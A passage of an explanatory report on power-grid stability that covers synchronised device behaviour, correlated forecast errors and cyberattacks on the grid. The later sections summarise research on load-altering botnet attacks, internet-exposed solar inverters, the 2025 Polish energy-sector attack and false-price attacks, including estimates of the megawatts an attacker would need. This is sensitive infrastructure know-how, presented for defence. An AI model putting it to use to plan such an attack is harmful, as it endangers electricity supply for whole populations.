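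From January 2012, new systems had to have different settings, and an ordinance that July extended the requirement to existing ones. Döring counts about 400,000 systems that needed the change, all larger than 10 kW, at an estimated cost of €175 million, or roughly €440 each. Most needed only new software or a new setting, but a qualified installer or the inverter's manufacturer had to make the change. Network operators had to find each owner, ask for the inverter's serial number and send someone. Owners who refused to cooperate could lose their subsidy.

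The ordinance's deadline of the end of 2014 was never realistic. Installers started around the end of 2012, and Döring expected them to retrofit between 8,500 and 11,000 systems a month. Even at the faster rate, they would have finished only 264,000 of the 400,000 systems in two years. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported in August that half were done, and attributed delays to the number of organisations involved. The government did not approve the equivalent change for the 49.5 hertz threshold, which affected about 21,000 plants, until December 2014.

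Inverters with the new settings reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, as the engineer Bernd Engel explains in Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. If each one cuts its output by 40% for every hertz above 50.2, 9 GW of solar power falls by 360 megawatts (MW) at 50.3 hertz. The old rule would have removed all of it. Giving each inverter its own cut-off between 50.2 and 51.2 hertz would also have worked, with about 900 MW switching off by 50.3 hertz.

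### A pulse every 60 seconds

A shared clock can synchronise devices as effectively as a shared threshold. In many countries, grid frequency has a small dip exactly once a minute. Engineers had noticed the dip before but disagreed about its cause. Proposed causes included hydroelectric turbines and the control of balancing reserve.

Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, trace the dip mainly to batteries that provide backup power to computers and other sensitive equipment. Their findings have since appeared in *Nature Energy*, according to *Mystery of 60-Second Fluctuations in Power Grids Solved*, an announcement from Forschungszentrum Jülich, the German research centre that led the work. The announcement attributes the dip to regular power checks by large battery systems. The direct measurements come from backup supplies, a narrower group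 than the batteries that trade on electricity markets.

The researchers first split each frequency recording into its repeating components. All nine grids they show, from Iceland's to continental Europe's, had a sharp component with a period of one minute. They then averaged thousands of minutes together to cancel random variation and leave only the repeating shape. In most of the grids, the frequency dropped as each minute began and then recovered, which suggests a brief rise in demand. The timing stayed fixed for years, whereas a natural resonance of the grid would have drifted as its power stations changed, so the more likely cause was equipment that follows a clock.

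Hartmann and colleagues searched for that equipment using more than 80 meters on the research centre's campus. The one-minute pattern appeared only at transformers supplying a building that had a battery-based backup system. A building with a computing centre but no such system did not show it. Inside one backup system, they measured a narrow spike in the battery's current every minute, and the manufacturer confirmed that the spikes came from self-tests. The researchers traced the effect through several transformers to the 110-kilovolt network.

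In two other buildings, with equipment from different manufacturers, demand peaked just after the start of every minute, and the timing never drifted. Many computers set their clocks over the internet to the same world time. If backup systems do this and test themselves on the minute, systems on opposite sides of a continent run their tests at the same time without communicating.

Generalizing from one campus to the whole world is less certain, though some independent evidence supports it. Mallorca's grid has its own frequency because it is linked to the mainland only by direct current. It did not show the pattern in late 2019 but did in 2025, after companies had installed batteries on the islands. However, a smart oven also drew power in regular one-minute peaks, and hydroelectric turbines may amplify the pattern. Hartmann and colleagues do not rule out other contributors.

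The effect is small. In the Nordic grid, the size of the pattern regularly exceeded 0.01 hertz in data up to 2020. That is a twentieth of the deviation at which protective equipment starts to disconnect plants in continental Europe. The pattern is still a problem because it keeps triggering the Nordic grid's everyday reserve, which responds to deviations however small. It also adds to any other disturbance under way.

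The power behind it is modest too. If the frequency follows a smooth wave with amplitude a and period T, and nothing but inertia resists the change, the imbalance has an amplitude of

P = 4π·a·E / (f·T)

where E is the energy stored in the rotating machines and f is the grid's target frequency. Suppose the machines on a 50-hertz grid store 200 gigajoules. An amplitude of 0.005 hertz with a period of 60 seconds then needs an imbalance of only about 4 MW. With half as much stored energy, the same 4 MW would produce an amplitude of 0.01 hertz.

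Something similar happened in Britain, where the frequency pattern grew between 2014 and 2021 but the power pattern behind it did not grow significantly. Hartmann and colleagues found this by using the system operator's estimates of inertia to convert frequency into power. The batteries were disturbing the grid about as much as before, but a disturbance of the same size now changed the frequency more.

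Manufacturers can fix this cheaply, at least in new equipment, by starting each battery's tests at a different second of the minute. One of the campus systems already changed its starting point every day, but a random one would be more reliable. The grid would still supply the same energy for the tests, but the demand would be spread evenly over the minute.

Electricity trading has its own clock, which causes larger and slower disturbances. Companies sell power in fixed blocks of time, and many power stations change their output when a new block begins. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026) finds that a market reform has reduced the resulting frequency deviations. Engineers had previously proposed shorter trading blocks for this purpose. If generation has to rise by 4,000 MW over an hour, hourly blocks encourage one step of 4,000 MW, while quarter-hour blocks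 allow four steps of 1,000 MW, although each step still comes at the same moment for everyone.

### Free electricity at eleven o'clock

In 2026, Australia created a new shared starting time through the Solar Sharer Offer, which lets households choose a tariff with free electricity for three hours in the middle of every day. The government announced the offer in November 2025. *Solar Sharer Offer*, from the federal energy department (DCCEEW), gives 1 July 2026 as the start date in New South Wales, South Australia and south-east Queensland.

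The effect was visible within months. Parkinson (2026), in *AEMO says batteries, big and small, cutting power prices*, reported in October that the head of AEMO, the Australian system operator, had described a major leap in demand at 11 a.m. each day. Vorrath (2026), in *Stunning example of market working*, followed with a chart that supports the remark, and attributed the leap to electric cars, batteries and household appliances.

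The scheme is largely meant to cause this jump in demand, because Australia often has more solar power at midday than it can use. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Solar Sharer Offer fact sheet* (2026), households that move their consumption out of peak periods should smooth demand and lower the cost of the whole system. The jump is probably beneficial over a whole day.

If 200,000 home batteries each start charging at 5 kW when the free period opens, demand rises by 1 GW almost at once. AEMO can prepare for this because it knows the time in advance, but power plants still have to change their output just as quickly. Demand can drop as sharply when the free period closes. The price is also zero on cloudy days, when there may be no extra solar power.

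The free hours begin at different times in different regions. Energy Innovation Toolkit, an official advice service, lists 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. for New South Wales and south-east Queensland, and noon to 3 p.m. for South Australia, all in local time. New South Wales puts its clocks forward in summer but Queensland does not, so the summer free periods begin at 11 a.m., noon and 12:30 p.m. Sydney time. In winter, New South Wales and Queensland start together. The summer stagger is an accident of time zones, but it divides one large step in demand into smaller ones, and a government could do the same on purpose. Victoria chose the same hours as New South Wales for a similar offer that began in October 2026, which makes the 11 a.m. step larger.

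Some of these households use timers, some have batteries that schedule their own charging, and some turn on the washing machine by hand. A learned controller would probably also use electricity during these hours, as it would during other cheap hours.

### How shared errors add up

Shared clocks and thresholds make devices do the same thing at the same time, and shared data can make their forecasts wrong by the same amount. Learning matters more for the forecast errors than for the clocks and thresholds, because many of the forecasts come from learned models.

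Suppose N homes each have a forecast of their own consumption, with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and the correlation between any two homes' errors is ρ. The typical error of the total follows the same formula as the combined power of the 100 batteries with correlated actions:

σ·√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

The first term under the root comes from each home's own error. The second comes from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of homes, and each pair adds a little if the two homes' errors tend to go the same way. There are so many pairs that the second term soon dominates as N grows. The table uses σ = 2 kW.

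| Correlation ρ | Total error, 10,000 homes (MW) | Total error, 1 million homes (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 1,095 |
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 |

If errors are independent, the total error for 10,000 homes is only 0.2 MW, because most of the errors cancel. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 11 MW, more than half the total if every home had the same error. For a million homes, even a correlation of 0.001, too small to notice in data from a few houses, makes the total error about 30 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

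Each error can be split into a part that all homes share, such as an unexpected cold spell, and a part specific to the home. With ρ = 0.3, the shared part is typically 1.1 kW and the specific part 1.7 kW. The specific part is larger, so it is the sensible one to reduce first when improving the forecast for a single home. But in the total for 10,000 homes, the shared part accounts for nearly all of the 11 MW.

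Belgium's solar forecast error of 26 April 2025, which Tolstrup and colleagues put at about 1 GW, shows how large a shared error can be. A million rooftop systems would cause an error of that size if each produced 1 kW more than expected. If each were wrong by 1 kW in a random direction, the total error would typically be about 1 MW, a thousand times smaller.

Trading helps less when companies make the same forecast error. When one company expects a surplus and another a shortage, the first can sell to the second shortly before delivery, and both errors disappear. But if a sunny day gives nearly every company a surplus, there are many sellers and few buyers. Tolstrup and colleagues expect forecasting to become harder as more generation sits behind customers' own meters. They also expect errors to grow during extreme weather, which tends to affect many companies at once.

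Passive balancing offers some protection against shared forecast errors, because batteries can respond to a surplus once it appears in the published imbalance, even if every forecast missed it. This is a reason to let companies respond to live data, despite the danger of overreaction.

### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Even if companies train their own models instead of sharing a forecast, the models may still make the same errors because they learn from similar data. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms.

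Most of the evidence comes from outside the electricity industry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture resembled each other more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

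Shared training data contributes to this. In a 2022 paper, *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used data about people and found that systems with common training data failed the same individuals more consistently. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, a 2021 study of image recognition, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk found that models' errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged. This suggests that controllers on a grid would make less correlated errors if companies used different kinds of software than if they all ran the same algorithm from different random seeds.

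None of these studies provides a value of ρ for a grid. Language models choose among a few answers, while a solar forecast can be wrong by any amount. Part of a solar forecast's error also has nothing to do with the model. For example, a cloud may arrive that nobody predicted, and every company's forecast will then be wrong, however different the models are.

More accurate forecasts can have more correlated errors even when the shared error has not grown. Suppose better models for the 10,000 homes with ρ = 0.3 reduce the home-specific part of each error from 1.7 to 0.5 kW but leave the shared part unchanged. Each home's typical error falls from 2 to 1.2 kW, and the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.83, but the total error stays at 11 MW. A high correlation between good forecasts may therefore mean only that the models have removed the avoidable errors. Adding errors back to make the forecasts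 look more diverse would be a mistake.

A second source of data can reduce the shared part of the forecast error. If half of the homes switch to another forecast that is equally accurate but whose shared error is independent, the total error falls from 11 to about 7.7 MW. The mixture is better than using the old forecast everywhere as long as the new forecast's shared error is less than 73% larger than the old one's. But an individual owner would still choose the more accurate forecast, and everyone else might do the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a similar result for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two employers that both adopt the more accurate screening algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each had used its own, less accurate method.

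Two weather services are unlikely to be fully independent because they draw on many of the same satellites and weather stations, which would reduce the benefit of adding a second forecast. If every home relies on a single source, an attacker who corrupts it could also mislead them all at once.

A controller can turn a small forecast error into a large error in power. A battery that charges in the cheapest hour has to compare forecast prices. If a fleet of these batteries expects €40 at two o'clock and €41 at three, a shared error of €2 can make the whole fleet charge in the wrong hour. If the two prices are €40 and €80, the same error does not change which hour they choose. Differences between homes make the batteries' behaviour less correlated, since a full battery cannot charge, whatever its forecast. Separate training can also add some variety, as it did among the five versions of the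 wind farm controller.

### Britain's random delay

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) address one kind of synchronisation in Britain by requiring a charger to wait for a random time before it starts charging a car or changes the charging power. By default, the wait is up to 600 seconds, chosen afresh each time to the nearest second. The charger must also support waits of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. According to the government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations*, the rules apply to charge points sold in Great Britain for private use at homes and workplaces.

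One million chargers that start together at 7 kW add 7 GW of demand. If their starting times are spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 700 MW per minute, and if they are spread over half an hour, it rises by about 233 MW per minute. The increase is also smooth. In a typical second of the ten-minute case, about 1,667 chargers start, give or take 41, so demand rises by 11.7 MW, give or take 0.3 MW.

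This smoothness depends on each charger drawing its own random number. If a manufacturer's chargers all used the same random seed, they would wait the same number of seconds and start together.

The rule also covers reductions, so it softens the change in demand at both the start and the end of a cheap period. It is useful beyond cheap periods because chargers share other settings too. The regulations define default charging hours, during which a charger operates regardless of when the car was plugged in, and weekday peak hours from 8 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 10 p.m. A default that begins as soon as the evening peak ends could start many chargers at 10 p.m.

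Owners lose very little from a short delay. With a delay of up to ten minutes, they would miss an average of five of Australia's 180 minutes of free electricity, or less than 3%. A battery that fills in two hours would still have time to fill completely.

An owner can cancel the delay, and a user can override it. It does not apply if another system has already imposed an equivalent one, for example when a trading company staggers its customers' cars. It is also switched off while the charger provides response services to the grid, because a charger that the system operator pays to react to a falling frequency within seconds would be useless if it waited ten minutes.

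### What random delay cannot fix

A random delay works best on an action that is short compared with the delay. A battery's self-test lasts a moment, so spreading the tests over a minute removes the pulse almost completely. But if ten cars on one street each need 14 kWh at 7 kW, they charge for two hours. A delay of up to ten minutes leaves all ten charging together for at least 110 minutes, and the transformer still has to carry 70 kW. Nationally, the million chargers still draw 7 GW once the last one has started. The delay gives power stations and reserve time to respond, but it doesn't lower a rebound peak.

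Random delays cannot correct errors in a shared forecast either. If a bad solar forecast causes a fleet to charge in the wrong hour, the delays will only shift the charging a few minutes later on average, and the shortage will be nearly as large.

Germany's inverters needed a different remedy because they were responding to an emergency. The first layer of European reserve reaches full power within 30 seconds, so a frequency problem may be over, or out of control, before a ten-minute delay ends. Shortening the delay to a few seconds would turn the loss of 9 GW into a steep ramp, but the reserve would still be 6 GW too small. The gradual response solves this by limiting how much power the inverters remove at each frequency.

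In a feedback loop, a random delay can do harm in the same way as late data. Suppose a fleet of car chargers reduces its demand when the published imbalance shows a shortage, and each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes before responding. The delays smooth the fleet's response, but the average charger acts on a figure that is five minutes older than when it was published.

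## How an attacker could use the coupling

An attacker could deliberately cause failures similar to the accidental swings, peaks and shared errors described so far. Someone who takes over many devices can switch them all at once, which researchers call a load-altering attack. An attacker can also falsify a price, forecast or software update that the devices rely on, causing their own software to respond wrongly without having to control any of them.

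### Switching millions of appliances

A botnet is a large group of internet-connected devices that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated a botnet of air conditioners, water heaters and other high-power appliances. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the simulation on a confidential model of a real North American regional grid and found much less damage.

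| Grid model | Sudden change in demand | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test grid with nine connection points (Soltan and colleagues) | +30% | All generators disconnect |
| Poland, summer 2004 (Soltan and colleagues) | +1% | One line fails, nobody loses power |
| Poland, summer 2004 (Soltan and colleagues) | +10% | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |
| Poland, summer 2008 (Soltan and colleagues) | +1% | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
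| North American region, over 5,000 connection points (Huang and colleagues) | +1% | No protective equipment acts |
| Same region | +10% | Protective equipment cuts off 5% of demand |
| Same region | +30% | Protective equipment cuts off 25% of demand, and parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
| Same region | −30% | A quarter of generation disconnects, and the frequency returns close to normal |

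The 2008 Polish result is the most alarming because 1% of demand was only 210 MW, or about 210,000 air conditioners. The extra demand overloaded lines, and when each line disconnected, its power shifted to others. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the 2004 grid held up better partly because its lines were already less heavily loaded.

### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is load shedding, in which relays automatically cut off blocks of customers when the frequency falls too low, so that demand matches supply again. Hospitals and other critical users stay connected. Soltan and colleagues left load shedding out of their frequency simulations. Huang and colleagues tested its effect on the same nine-point grid with a 15% increase in demand. All the generators disconnected without load shedding, whereas with it, 15% of demand lost power but every generator and line stayed in service.

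The studies also treat overloaded lines differently. In *BlackIoT*, a line fails as soon as it carries more than its rated power. A real overloaded line heats up and sags, and operators may run it above its rating in an emergency. In Huang and colleagues' model, a line disconnects only if its current exceeds twice its limit, after a delay that depends on the size of the overload. Allowing some overload is more realistic, but the threshold may be too high, since a sagging line can touch a tree long before its current reaches twice the limit.

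The strongest argument against the 2008 result is that operators already prepare for disturbances larger than a 1% rise in demand. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working after losing any single component, such as a power station or a line. Texas holds at least 2,700 MW of reserve in case it loses two nuclear units at once, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW. Huang and colleagues conclude that a grid that collapses after a 1% increase was already breaking the N-1 rule. If so, the Polish simulation mainly shows how fragile an overloaded grid is.

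Real grids sometimes break the rule without their operators knowing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that protective devices with the wrong settings have caused blackouts, but their simulation assumes that every device works. Some protections also rely on a communication network, which could be slow or fail during an attack. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulator that models this network together with the grid.

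Huang and colleagues' results are reassuring only about a complete blackout. In their 10% case, load shedding disconnects about 4,100 MW of customer demand to keep the power on for everyone else. But an attack of that size would need more than eight million air conditioners. Neither study models the local networks that supply homes, so neither could show the overloaded street transformers that simulations of home batteries and electric cars predict.

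### How much power an attacker would need

In *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025) compared the power needed for an attack with the capacity of Sweden's flexible equipment. They scaled the nine-point grid to Swedish conditions and checked it against three real incidents. In this model, a sudden increase in demand of 1,400 MW, or 8% of average generation, pushed the frequency below 49.5 hertz. A 2023 forecast put Sweden's flexible batteries, heat pumps, chargers and similar equipment at 1,747 MW in 2025, so an attacker would have needed to control four-fifths of it at once.

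An attacker who controlled only the large batteries, about 1,000 MW, would have achieved much less. If the batteries suddenly released that much power, Sweden's reserves would keep the frequency within its normal range, assuming the reserves responded fully and at once. Switching demand on and off repeatedly for almost three hours did not make the swings grow.

A frequency below 49.5 hertz is serious but does not necessarily cause a blackout. In April 2023, Sweden lost 2,130 MW of generation and the frequency fell to 49.3 hertz. The grid recovered without automatic load shedding, which would have started at 48.8 hertz. The risk may increase, because the same forecast expects 8,000 MW of flexible equipment by 2030. An attack equal to 8% of expected demand would then require about a quarter of that capacity. However, more than half of the capacity would be hydrogen plants, and a few industrial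 sites are probably easier to protect than hundreds of thousands of homes.

An attacker needs to control more power on a larger grid. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that moving continental Europe's frequency by 1 hertz takes 2 to 3.5 times the first-layer reserve. That reserve is now 3,450 MW, so the attacker would need about 7 to 12 GW, the load of about 1 to 1.7 million car chargers at 7 kW each.

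These figures depend on inertia. In Soltan and colleagues' simulations, some changes in demand were harmless on a grid with high inertia but pushed the frequency past the generators' limits when inertia was low. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) extends this kind of study to a 36-zone model of Great Britain.

### Solar inverters within an attacker's reach

Most studies of load-altering attacks assume that the attacker already controls the devices. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) instead counted the solar inverters and monitoring systems that anyone can reach over the public internet. They found 66,379 in more than 150 countries. At least 11,826 appeared to run software with known security flaws, although the researchers inferred this from version numbers and did not test whether the flaws could be exploited. Four months after a first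 scan, 64% of the devices it found were still reachable.

The researchers then studied the Hawaiian island of Oahu, which has a peak demand of 1,100 MW, and found 571 vulnerable devices with a combined capacity of 41.1 MW. An attacker who controlled the inverters could use their reactive power to disturb the voltage directly, which is hard to do by switching appliances. In the simulated worst cases, voltage fell below 80% of normal at 18 of 37 connection points, and 6 of 89 lines carried up to 12% more than their rating.

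Raymaker and colleagues calculated the worst case separately for each connection point and line, so the results do not describe 18 simultaneous voltage failures. They also assumed that one attacker controlled every vulnerable inverter. Even so, the voltage drops are surprisingly large for inverters that amount to less than 4% of peak demand. The equations that describe a grid can have several solutions, and a program searching for the lowest voltage may return one that a real grid would not settle into. Simulating the voltages over time would be a useful check.

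Using Australian data, Hui (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, concludes more cautiously that only a carefully planned attack on inverters would have a significant effect, but that attacking a fairly small share of rooftop solar would be enough.

Manufacturers and installers often manage inverters through their own online platforms, or vendor clouds. An attacker who took over a platform could send commands to every inverter on it, without having to find exposed inverters one by one. According to industry figures cited by Raymaker and colleagues, the ten largest manufacturers account for at least 86% of inverter shipments worldwide. If one manufacturer supplied the inverters for 15% of a country's 30 GW of solar panels, its platform could control up to 4.5 GW on a very sunny day, more than continental Europe's first-layer reserve.

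This risk depends on how many megawatts a single login or software update can change. Sales figures are only a rough guide to that number, because some owners never connect their inverters and some installers manage equipment from several manufacturers through one platform.

### The attack on Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control and communication equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, states that the farms kept generating, but the local grid companies lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. The national system operator saw no effect on grid stability.

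The attackers had enough access to put generation at risk. But according to CERT Polska's analysis, losing all the farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish system at the time. Raymaker and colleagues cite an estimate that a broader attack could have removed more than a gigawatt. That is about a third of the sudden loss the European grid can absorb, so it would be dangerous mainly alongside another failure.

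The same attackers tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software stopped them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that another attack in December 2025 had reached a smaller heat and power plant. Its steam turbine shut down, which briefly interrupted electricity generation, although the plant's 50,000 heat customers noticed nothing. The campaign therefore did affect generation, even though the wind and solar farms kept running.

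CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group.

The official account of the attack on the farms describes deliberate damage to equipment, with no attempt to make controllers react to one another. The farms all had weak security. Devices from several manufacturers still had their default passwords, and CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry often reuse accounts across many sites. Shared passwords can therefore cause correlated failures, just as shared settings or forecasts can.

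### False prices

Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, studied an attacker who changes the prices that households receive. In their model, the operator announces a new price every half hour, before it knows how much electricity households will use. Simply setting the price to suit the previous period's demand made it swing between its lowest and highest permitted values, even without an attack. Tan and colleagues therefore designed a gentler rule:

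new price = old price − 2η·e / (s + w)

Here e is the surplus of scheduled generation over demand. For each dollar the price rises, generation rises by s megawatts and demand falls by w megawatts. The operator chooses η, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the price reacts to an error.

If the operator has estimated s and w correctly, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 2η. If generation and demand together respond m times as strongly as the operator expects, the multiplier becomes 1 − 2ηm, and the error grows when m exceeds 1/η.

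| η | An error of 100 MW over the next three rounds (MW) | Extra response needed to make the loop unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60, 36, 22 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | −60, 36, −22 | 25% |
| 0.95 | −90, 81, −73 | 5% |

False prices can supply that extra response. Households in the model react more strongly when prices are low, so falsely low prices can make the loop unstable, while falsely high ones can't. Sending old prices can also destabilize it, but only if more than half of the households receive them. Otherwise, the households with the current price respond strongly enough to keep the loop stable.

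In a simulation of 1,405 houses, outdated prices caused swings that overloaded local equipment by up to 350%, enough to trip circuit breakers and black out the area. In a milder case, the swings died away harmlessly but returned on the twelfth day, when ordinary demand had changed, so a calm week after an attack is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

### Why a smaller push can be enough

The margins in the table protect the grid from honest mistakes as well as attacks, and ordinary growth can use them up. Suppose an operator with η = 0.5 starts with a margin of 100%, and new batteries then raise the real response by 80% without the operator noticing. An attacker can use up the rest of the margin by increasing the response by only about 11%. Growth also reduces the margin in passive balancing. A fleet with a loop gain of 0.5 becomes unstable if its response doubles, but once the loop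 gain has reached 0.95, an increase of just over 5% is enough.

Tan and colleagues' finding that high prices are harmless may not apply to batteries. The households in their study can only use less electricity when the price rises, but a battery can start selling, so a falsely high price could trigger a large response. If homes receive prices a day ahead, the feedback is slower, but a false price could still move a whole fleet's charging into an hour for which no retailer had bought the power.

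A corrupted forecast could do similar damage. A deliberate error as large as Belgium's accidental forecast error in April 2025 would leave the grid with about the same surplus. A malicious software update is worse than a false price or forecast in that it can change how every device behaves until somebody replaces the update.

### Have attackers used learned controllers?

None of the incidents or attack studies described here relied on learned controllers reacting to one another. Such an attack could still have gone unnoticed, since nobody has publicly identified the software behind the Dutch swings, and a deliberate cause would be harder to find. But an attacker who can already control many devices or falsify the prices sent to them has little reason to depend on interactions that are hard to predict.

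A false price signal could do more harm if a controller retrains on recorded prices, because the controller might keep acting on what it learned from the false ones after the attack has ended. Companies can reduce this risk by removing suspicious data before retraining and keeping an earlier version of the controller ready to restore.

### Checking what the devices receive

A digital signature lets a device verify who sent a price or update and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the contents are correct. If an attacker controls the sender, or a forecast was wrong before the sender signed it, every device will still accept the message. Signatures are also useless if nobody turns the checks on. At the Polish farms, some of the damaged controllers could have verified the signature on new software, but none had this feature enabled. Even if it had been enabled, a flaw in the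 controllers' software would have let an attacker get around it.

A plausibility check compares a new price with recent ones or with something the device can measure itself, such as grid frequency. Frequency reveals little about the balance in one European country, because the whole continent shares it. Rejecting extreme prices is risky, because genuine prices are often extreme when the batteries' response is most useful. If every battery applies the same price limit, a real shortage could make the whole fleet stop responding at the same time. It would be safer for each device to reduce its response gradually as the price becomes less plausible.

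*Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano, 2014) proposes smoothing the price and choosing the interval between price changes to reduce the impact of attacks. If each battery responds to the average of the new price and its previous smoothed price, it in effect moves halfway to its target each round. This tripled the largest stable loop gain in the earlier battery example. Tan and colleagues recommend a smaller η for a similar reason. Both measures also slow the response to a real shortage.

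### Limiting sudden changes

A ramp limit inside each device works even if the signal is false. If 1,000 MW of batteries may change their output by only 20% of capacity per minute, their output can change by at most 100 MW in the 30 seconds that Europe's first-layer reserve takes to reach full power. It can still change by the full 1,000 MW in five minutes, so the limit slows the change without reducing its total size. Batteries paid to respond to the frequency within seconds need an exemption.

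The limit is only useful if an attacker can't remove it. Manufacturers could build it into hardware or into settings that nobody can change remotely. But if the limit later turned out to be wrong, someone would have to visit every device, as installers did for hundreds of thousands of German solar systems.

Staged updates limit the damage from bad software. A company that installs a new version on 1% of a 1,000 MW fleet puts only 10 MW at risk, and it can stop the rollout if those devices malfunction. Staging works well for faults that appear in individual devices, but it can miss faults that appear only when many devices interact.

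The earlier fleet of fifty batteries has a loop gain of 0.5. An update that raises each battery's response from 0.01 to 0.024 MW per megawatt of shortage would increase the loop gain to 0.57 after five batteries have it and to 0.85 after 25. The fleet would become unstable only when the 36th battery received the update, after the company had seen 35 apparently successful installations.

Monitoring could give an earlier warning. With the original software, 3% of a disturbance remains after five rounds, compared with 44% when half of the batteries have been updated. An operator that tracked how quickly swings fade could stop the update at that point, while the grid was still stable. Watching only for devices that switch at the same moment is less reliable, because an hour of cheap electricity makes them do so every day. Monitoring also depends on communication links, which the attackers in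 Poland destroyed.

### Vendors and reserves

Buying from several manufacturers reduces the share of a fleet that one bad update can affect. But the Polish attackers damaged equipment from several manufacturers, and different brands may respond to the same price or be on the same installer's platform. Each additional manufacturer also has to keep its own systems secure. The inverter company Enphase, for example, told Raymaker and colleagues that it was working to make fewer of its devices reachable from the internet, and the number they found fell from 451 to 394 between scans.

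System operators usually size reserves for the failure of a large power station or line. Soltan and colleagues recommend that they also prepare for attacks on appliances, including by keeping enough inertia and spare line capacity. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes ways to set the output of generators so that no line is overloaded immediately after such an attack, or operators can quickly clear any overloads. This protection can make electricity more expensive even when there is no attack.

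A fleet that one platform controls should count as a single power station in these calculations. If the platform can switch off 4.5 GW and the grid can absorb a loss of only 3 GW, the grid operator could buy another 1.5 GW of reserve. It may be cheaper to divide the platform into separate parts, so that no single login or update reaches more than 3 GW. The calculation for batteries has to include the change of direction, because 1,000 MW of batteries that switch from charging to discharging shift the balance by 2,000 MW.

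Batteries also provide a growing share of the reserve. If 500 MW of a 3,000 MW reserve comes from batteries with the same software as the failing fleet, the operator may have only 2,500 MW left when it needs all 3,000 MW.
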